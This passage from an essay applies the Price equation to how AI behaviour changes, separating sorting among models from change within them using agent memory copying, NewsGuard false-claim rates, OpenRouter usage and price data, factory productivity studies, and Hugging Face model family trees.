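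The balance changes if the copies learn the same thing. If each had reached 0.60, the average would still have risen by 0.10, but overwriting would have added nothing. This resembles Lo and Zhao's result that learning weakens selection by removing the differences it acts on. Merging the four memories could also remove the differences without any sorting, by leaving every copy at the old average of 0.60.

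Copying matters more over several rounds. Suppose the four copies again gain 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 in the second month. They all start from 0.75, so the fourth reaches 1.00, and after a second overwriting, every copy approves every request. If the chain had never copied a memory, the rates would be 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 1.00, an average of 0.70. If it had wiped the memories every night, all four rates would still be 0.50.

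Inheritance could also be incomplete. The chain's agents differ only in their memories, but agents with different system prompts might respond differently to the same notes. If the overwriting moved the first three copies only 60% of the way to 0.75, as the swaps did on average in Alisch and colleagues' experiment, they would end at 0.65, 0.67 and 0.69, and the average of all the copies would be 0.69. Sorting would still contribute +0.15 in the second step, but imperfect inheritance would subtract 0.06.

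### What makes a learned change heritable?

Anthropic's memory stores already let an operator do what the chain did, by exporting one agent's memories or attaching its store to any number of new sessions. But Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that several agents can also work with the same store at once, and their edits reach all the sessions that use it. As far as their notes go, agents that share a store from the start amount to one individual. They learn together, so the change is transformational, and there are no differences between their memories to sort. Sorting requires agents that learn separately for a while before somebody copies the results.

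Pooling lies between these cases. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a research preview feature in which Claude reads a memory store and the records of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a reorganised store. The old store stays intact, so the operator can compare the two and discard the new one. Where entries conflict, the feature keeps the latest value, which is sorting among notes, but the most recent notes may not be the most useful.

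The reports of success come from Anthropic's customers. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the legal AI company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks once they used dreaming, though the announcement doesn't give the starting rate. Anthropic also quotes a customer whose agents remember common problems between sessions and now verify documents 30% faster. These examples show that companies are pooling what agents learn, but not how many do.

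A company can also train the next model on records of what its agents did. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user's settings allow it. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces. Habits passed on through training could reach every user of the new model, but the training data mixes records from many conversations. A habit that one user's assistant picked up will probably have little effect on the new model unless many other assistants picked it up too.

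The most widely used memories are the hardest for other agents to inherit. OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory for hundreds of millions of users, but each memory personalises only one user's assistant. Claude Code doesn't share its notes between machines. Docker's *Memory Tool* gives agents a small database and keeps it on the local computer by default, even when the agent came from a shared online copy. If a thousand people download such an agent, they will have a thousand separate memories and no automatic way for a successful one to spread. For now, learning during use probably adds mostly transformational change, along with a lot of variation that selection doesn't act on.

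Privacy settings and resets limit inheritance further. If a ChatGPT user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the memories drawn from those chats for deletion within 30 days. Temporary chats create no memories. ChatGPT's improved memory is off by default in workspaces for healthcare and other regulated work. Anthropic's managed agents don't qualify for use with health data under HIPAA, the American privacy law.

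Users can move what one assistant remembers about them to a rival product. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells new customers to ask their old assistant for everything it remembers about them and paste the answer into Claude. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, and Anthropic warns that the import can fail. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar procedure that can also transfer whole chat histories, which Google may use to train its models. Google doesn't offer this import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

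Portable memories affect sorting among products too. Someone whose assistant has learned their preferences over two years has a reason to stay with it even if a rival is better. If they can take the memory with them, switching is easier, and differences between the underlying models should matter more to their choice.

### When the model changes but the memory stays

A memory store can outlast the model that filled it, because the operator can attach the store to a session that uses a newer model. Whether the learned behaviour also survives depends on how the new model responds to the old text.

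*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested this with AI models that control robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a set of lessons from experience, which other models then read unchanged. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate across 26 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in scenes where it had almost always failed with only the basic memory for each task. But the lessons didn't pass on low-level movement habits that GPT-6 Astra had never written down.

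Other experiments found smaller gains or none. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with memories from another model, stronger or weaker, than with none, but they did best with their own. *MemCollab* (2026) also found that an agent can do worse with another model's memory than with its own, because stored knowledge reflects the reasoning style of the model that produced it. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), other models' memories raised a small model's scores on two tests by about 1.3 points, while larger models' scores stayed about the same or fell slightly.

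Researchers are trying to make memories easier to transfer between models. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) trains one language model to write memories and another to rewrite them for whichever model will read them next. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) shows that a memory manager trained for one Qwen model also works with others in the same series. This suggests that a company could keep its memory manager when it upgrades within one model family, but it is weaker evidence that a customer could do so when switching suppliers.

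Instructions written for older models can also become a nuisance. Claude Code has a command that checks a programmer's files for these and other problems and proposes edits. Each edit changes the memory's lineage, much as an engineer's patch changes a product's lineage.

If the chain of shops replaced its model but kept the notes, a written rule to approve refunds under £20 would probably survive. A general leniency that the old model had developed from reading a long record of grateful customers might disappear, even though the record remained. Past sorting among the four copies would then affect the new agents only through habits that the new model also picks up from the notes.

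## How much of the change in AI is sorting?

No published study appears to have split a change in the behaviour of AI systems into sorting and within-lineage change. Such a split requires records of both behaviour and use, which have been collected separately. Auditors have tested the same chatbots at different dates without recording how many people used each one, and economists have tracked the use of several hundred models without testing whether any model's behaviour changed. The economists' figures do allow a split for one trait, price.

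Anyone who applies the Price equation has to choose a trait, a population, a measure of use, two dates, and a rule for deciding which later systems descend from which earlier ones. Each choice can change the result, and some can reverse its sign.

### False claims from ten chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has one of the few records of how the same named chatbots behaved a year apart. It asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and counts how often they repeat them. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the rate for ten chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Because each chatbot counts equally at both dates, the sorting term is zero and all 17 percentage points of the increase are change within lineages.

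The chatbots had changed. In August 2024 they gave no answer to 31% of the questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that their makers had trained most of them to decline most questions about news and politics. A year later they searched the web and answered every question, sometimes drawing on sites that propagandists had set up.

The change users experienced could have been larger or smaller than 17 points, because people don't use the ten chatbots equally. News reports, including The Decoder's and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok credibility study shows Google misleads less*, give the rates at both dates for four of the ten. The 2024 average for the other six follows from those rates and the overall rate.

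| Chatbot | False claims, August 2024 | False claims, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini | 7% | 17% |
| Mistral's Le Chat | 37% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 0% | 47% |
| The other six, on average | about 21% | 40% |
| All ten, equally weighted | 18% | 35% |

A split weighted by use would need the separate 2024 rates of the other six, especially ChatGPT's, and each chatbot's share of news questions at both dates. The shares matter because the average would not have changed if everyone had used Claude throughout, but would have risen by 47 points if everyone had used Perplexity.

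Even with complete data, the two forms of the equation could give opposite results for whether switching made things better or worse. Suppose a tenth of the market moved from Mistral to Perplexity during the year. In the standard form, which uses the old rates, the move is an improvement of 3.7 points, because Perplexity repeated no false claims in August 2024. In the alternative form, which uses the new rates, the same move is a worsening of 1 point.

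The size of the increase also depends on how the trait is defined. Out of every 100 questions in August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 and repeated a false claim in 18, so about 26% of the answers they gave were false. Measured this way, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, about half the increase NewsGuard reported.

The choice of dates also matters. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the rate for 11 chatbots at 20%, a month before the 35%. A comparison that ended in July would have found hardly any change since August 2024. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at a little over 28%. The claims change with the news, so some of this movement probably comes from easier or harder questions. The rates for single chatbots are also rough. They are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that NewsGuard scored thirty answers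 from each. With so few answers, a chatbot whose true rate was 37% could easily score 28% or 46%.

### A split for prices

Usage figures are easier to find for models that programmers reach through an API. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models from nearly every major developer. It publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) each model handles. According to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), OpenRouter's pages have shown daily figures for each model since January 2025, along with prices and the applications that use the model most. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic and found substantial use of open-weight models.

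Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed the weekly use of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of weights sold under one name. They found that the average price buyers paid per token fell by 17% a year, even though the prices of versions already on sale, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year. The average fell because buyers moved to cheaper versions, many of them new.

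These two rates are enough for a rough Price equation. If the average price starts at 100, it is 83 a year later. Since existing prices rose by 11%, the changes in shares alone must have brought the average down to 83/1.11, or about 75. The price rises then brought it up to 83. Applying the price rises first gives the alternative form of the equation.

| Form of the equation | Changes in versions' shares | Price changes within versions | Total |
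|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −25 | +8 | −17 |
| Alternative | −28 | +11 | −17 |

Either way, variational change accounts for more than the whole fall, and within-lineage change partly offset it. The first column combines the arrival of new versions, the withdrawal of old ones, and switching among the rest, because the published rates don't separate them.

The second column is weaker because it depends largely on two popular versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developers raised low launch prices after buyers had adopted them. If each version counts equally, existing prices fell by 14% a year instead of rising. Combining that figure with the 17% would make price cuts seem to explain nearly everything. There are other sources of error. The annual rates are averages over more than two and a half years, list prices leave out private discounts, and growing demand for coding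 can change the average price even if nobody switches models for a given job.

Price is also an unusual trait because a company can change it without changing the model. Still, the result fits a wider pattern in the data. At a fixed level of capability and speed, the price of using a model fell by 71% a year, through new versions rather than price cuts. Average prices fell much less because buyers also moved to more capable models.

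### Versions, companies and applications

Capability, unlike price, can't change within a version. Zhang and colleagues give each version a single capability score, based on its results across many benchmarks, because its weights stay the same after release. If we treat each version as a lineage, then by definition capability doesn't change within a lineage, so the whole rise in the average capability of the models in use is variational.

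Versions replace one another quickly. The typical frontier version (one among the most capable tenth when it appeared) lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% after a year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer versions from rival companies took 84% of the lost share of use and that the company's own newer versions took 14%. If customers prefer to stay with a company they already use, the second estimate rises to about a third.

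The 84% does not measure sorting among companies. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the market and each releases a new version. If the customers of every old version spread evenly over the five new ones, rivals take 80% of each old version's share, but every company still has a fifth of the market. When the change is traced by company, sorting is zero and all the improvement is within-lineage change.

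The history of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much can depend on this. In early 2025 it earned more than 80% of the revenue from paid models on OpenRouter. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Anthropic's next version. By version, this was one of the largest sorting events in the data. By model family, whatever part of the share went to the successor did not leave the lineage at all. (Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, so some of it probably did leave.)

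Splitting the growth in capability by company requires each company's share of use and the average capability of its models at both dates. Both can be calculated from the records Zhang and colleagues assembled, but they published a split of the share that versions lose, not of the growth in capability.

They did publish one split that has the same form as the Price equation. It covers 277 applications, such as coding assistants, that send requests through OpenRouter. An old model can lose share because applications drop it, or because the applications that use it lose business to others. Over the first six months of a frontier version's life, changes inside applications accounted for 116% of its decline, and changes in the applications' sizes accounted for −16%, because the ones that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest.

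If we treat each application as the individual and its reliance on a given model as the trait, the 116% is within-lineage change and the −16% is sorting. So the turnover that is purely variational among versions is almost purely transformational among applications. Someone who used the same coding assistant all year would have seen it change in place. (OpenRouter shows only the ten models that each application uses most, so a model drops out of view before its decline is complete.)

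The sorting among versions does look like selection for capability. Zhang and colleagues compared versions from the same developer, allowing for price, speed and several other features, and found that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. From this figure and the pace at which new models improve, they calculated that an unchanged version should lose ground at a rate that corresponds to losing about 94% of its share to other products in a year. Their separate accounting of which products gained the share, which doesn't use the capability scores, gives about 92%.

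Differences between uses also suggest that buyers choose for capability. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but took about seven months to lose half their share of role-play, and capability affected buyers' choices more in programming. Translation doesn't fit this pattern, because the same calculation predicts a decline there and the data show none. Buyers might also want something that usually accompanies high benchmark scores, such as reliability. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in several ways and the estimate changed little, although an experiment would be more convincing.

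Retirement contributes very little to this sorting, because nearly all of a version's users have left by the time it is shut down. Typically, a version is about 11 months old and has 2.5% of its peak share left when its developer announces its withdrawal, and it is about 16 months old when the developer shuts it down.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though, because they chose a service that lets them switch models by changing one line of text. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. The data also leave out consumer products such as ChatGPT, whose makers usually move everyone to a new model when they release it. The old version may disappear just as fast while the product keeps its users. The within-lineage share of the change is therefore likely to be much larger among named consumer products than the figures for API versions suggest.

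### Splitting the productivity of factories

Economists have long had to separate these two kinds of change in industry. An industry can become more productive because its factories improve or because the better factories take business from the worse ones. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) followed individual American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987. Productivity, measured as output relative to labour, equipment and materials combined, grew by about 10% in that period.

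They used two formulas. The first weights each plant's improvement by its initial share of output and keeps the interaction between improvement and growth in share as a separate term. The second uses the average of each plant's initial and final shares, which splits the interaction between the two main terms. The last two rows of the table come from adding the first row's interaction to one main term or the other, as the two forms of the Price equation do.

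| Formula | Within plants | Between surviving plants | Interaction | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Average shares | 65% | 10% | | 25% |
| Interaction added to the within term | 82% | −8% | | 26% |
| Interaction added to the between term | 48% | 26% | | 26% |

The within-plant share for the same factories thus ranges from 48% to 82%. Estimates of the contribution from sorting among surviving plants range from slightly negative to a quarter of growth. Only the figure for entry and exit hardly changes, and even that depends on the benchmark used to judge entering and exiting plants. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, a later paper on the method, argues that the usual formulas choose this benchmark badly. In its data on Slovenian manufacturing, it finds that the resulting error is up to 10 percentage points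 of productivity growth over five years.

The result depends as much on how size is measured as on the formula. For output per hour of work, Foster and colleagues' first formula gives a within-plant share of 45% if they weight plants by output, but 77% if they weight them by hours worked. One reason is that some plants, notably in steel, cut their workforce while becoming more productive, so their share of hours fell. In AI, an expensive model has a larger share of revenue than of tokens, so weighting models by revenue could similarly give a different result from weighting them by tokens.

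Errors in the data can also look like sorting or hide it. If a plant's recorded output is too high, its productivity and its share of output both look too high, and the two seem to rise together. Foster and colleagues prefer the first formula in principle but note that the second is less sensitive to such errors because it averages the shares. An AI audit that took both use and behaviour from the same company's logs would need a similar precaution.

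The longer the interval between two measurements, the more of the change comes from entry and exit. Over one year, new American plants had about 1% of employment at the end, and closing plants had about 2% at the start. Over ten years, these figures were 26% and 28%. Since a frontier model keeps about 4% of its share after a year, an annual comparison of AI versions would mostly show entry. Monthly figures would show much more of the switching among versions that were on sale at both dates.

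The results also depended on the state of the economy. With the second formula, improvement within plants supplied about half of productivity growth in periods that ended in a downturn and about 80% in a boom. In the AI market, the share of change due to sorting in one year might be just as poor a predictor of the next year's share.

### Open-weight models and their descendants

Open-weight models are closer to what Lewontin had in mind, because downloaded copies don't change while some models become more common than others. A successful model can also have many fine-tuned descendants and continue to exist alongside them.

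Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these family relationships using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. Many records name the model from which a developer made the new one, so the researchers could draw family trees. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, but only two had descendants of their own.

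The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the text of the models' records, which list details such as licence, language and task. They gave rare terms more weight than common ones and calculated how much each pair of records overlapped. They included only fine-tuned models here, since compressed versions and adapters rarely have further descendants. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. This is evidence of inheritance, at least in how developers describe their models.

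However, models on Hugging Face that were fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has ten traits, and one trait changes at random in each of its two offspring. Each offspring differs from the parent in one trait, but the siblings usually differ from each other in two. If the same change occurs in both, they still differ from the parent in one trait but are identical to each other. The siblings on Hugging Face were closer to the second case, so their developers must have been making many of the same changes.

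Individual traits tended to change in one direction. Licences differed between parent and offspring in 15% of about 320,000 cases. Of these changes, 84% fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones and to "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open. Some of the changes may have broken the terms of the original licence. The stated task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes also fitted one ordering. Models that listed many languages tended to have offspring that listed only a few, usually including English. On average, the parent's description was about twice as long as the offspring's.

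Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits exert environmental pressure in these directions. They may be right, but a consistent difference between parents and offspring belongs to the within-lineage term of the Price equation. Permissive licences could spread in this way even if models with restrictive licences had just as many descendants. "Day-ta" spread similarly, since it depended on speakers switching from the other pronunciation. Open weights make sorting easier to observe, but directed change still produces the new variants, and Hendrycks's stricter conditions exclude this "developmental bias".

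The records also contain little information about how the models behave. The descriptions of about 30% of derivative models mention automatic generation, and the researchers think common software packages write this text. Siblings might therefore look alike in the records because their developers used the same upload tool, even if only one of them flatters its users. Studying sycophancy in these families would require giving the same test to a sample of parents and offspring.

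The sorting term is also missing, because the researchers don't report whether models with a given trait have more descendants. Their published dataset includes family links, download counts and dates, so it should be possible to find out for traits such as licence and language. The result would again depend on the measure of success. At the time of the study, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct descendants, while the most downloaded model was one that detects explicit images.
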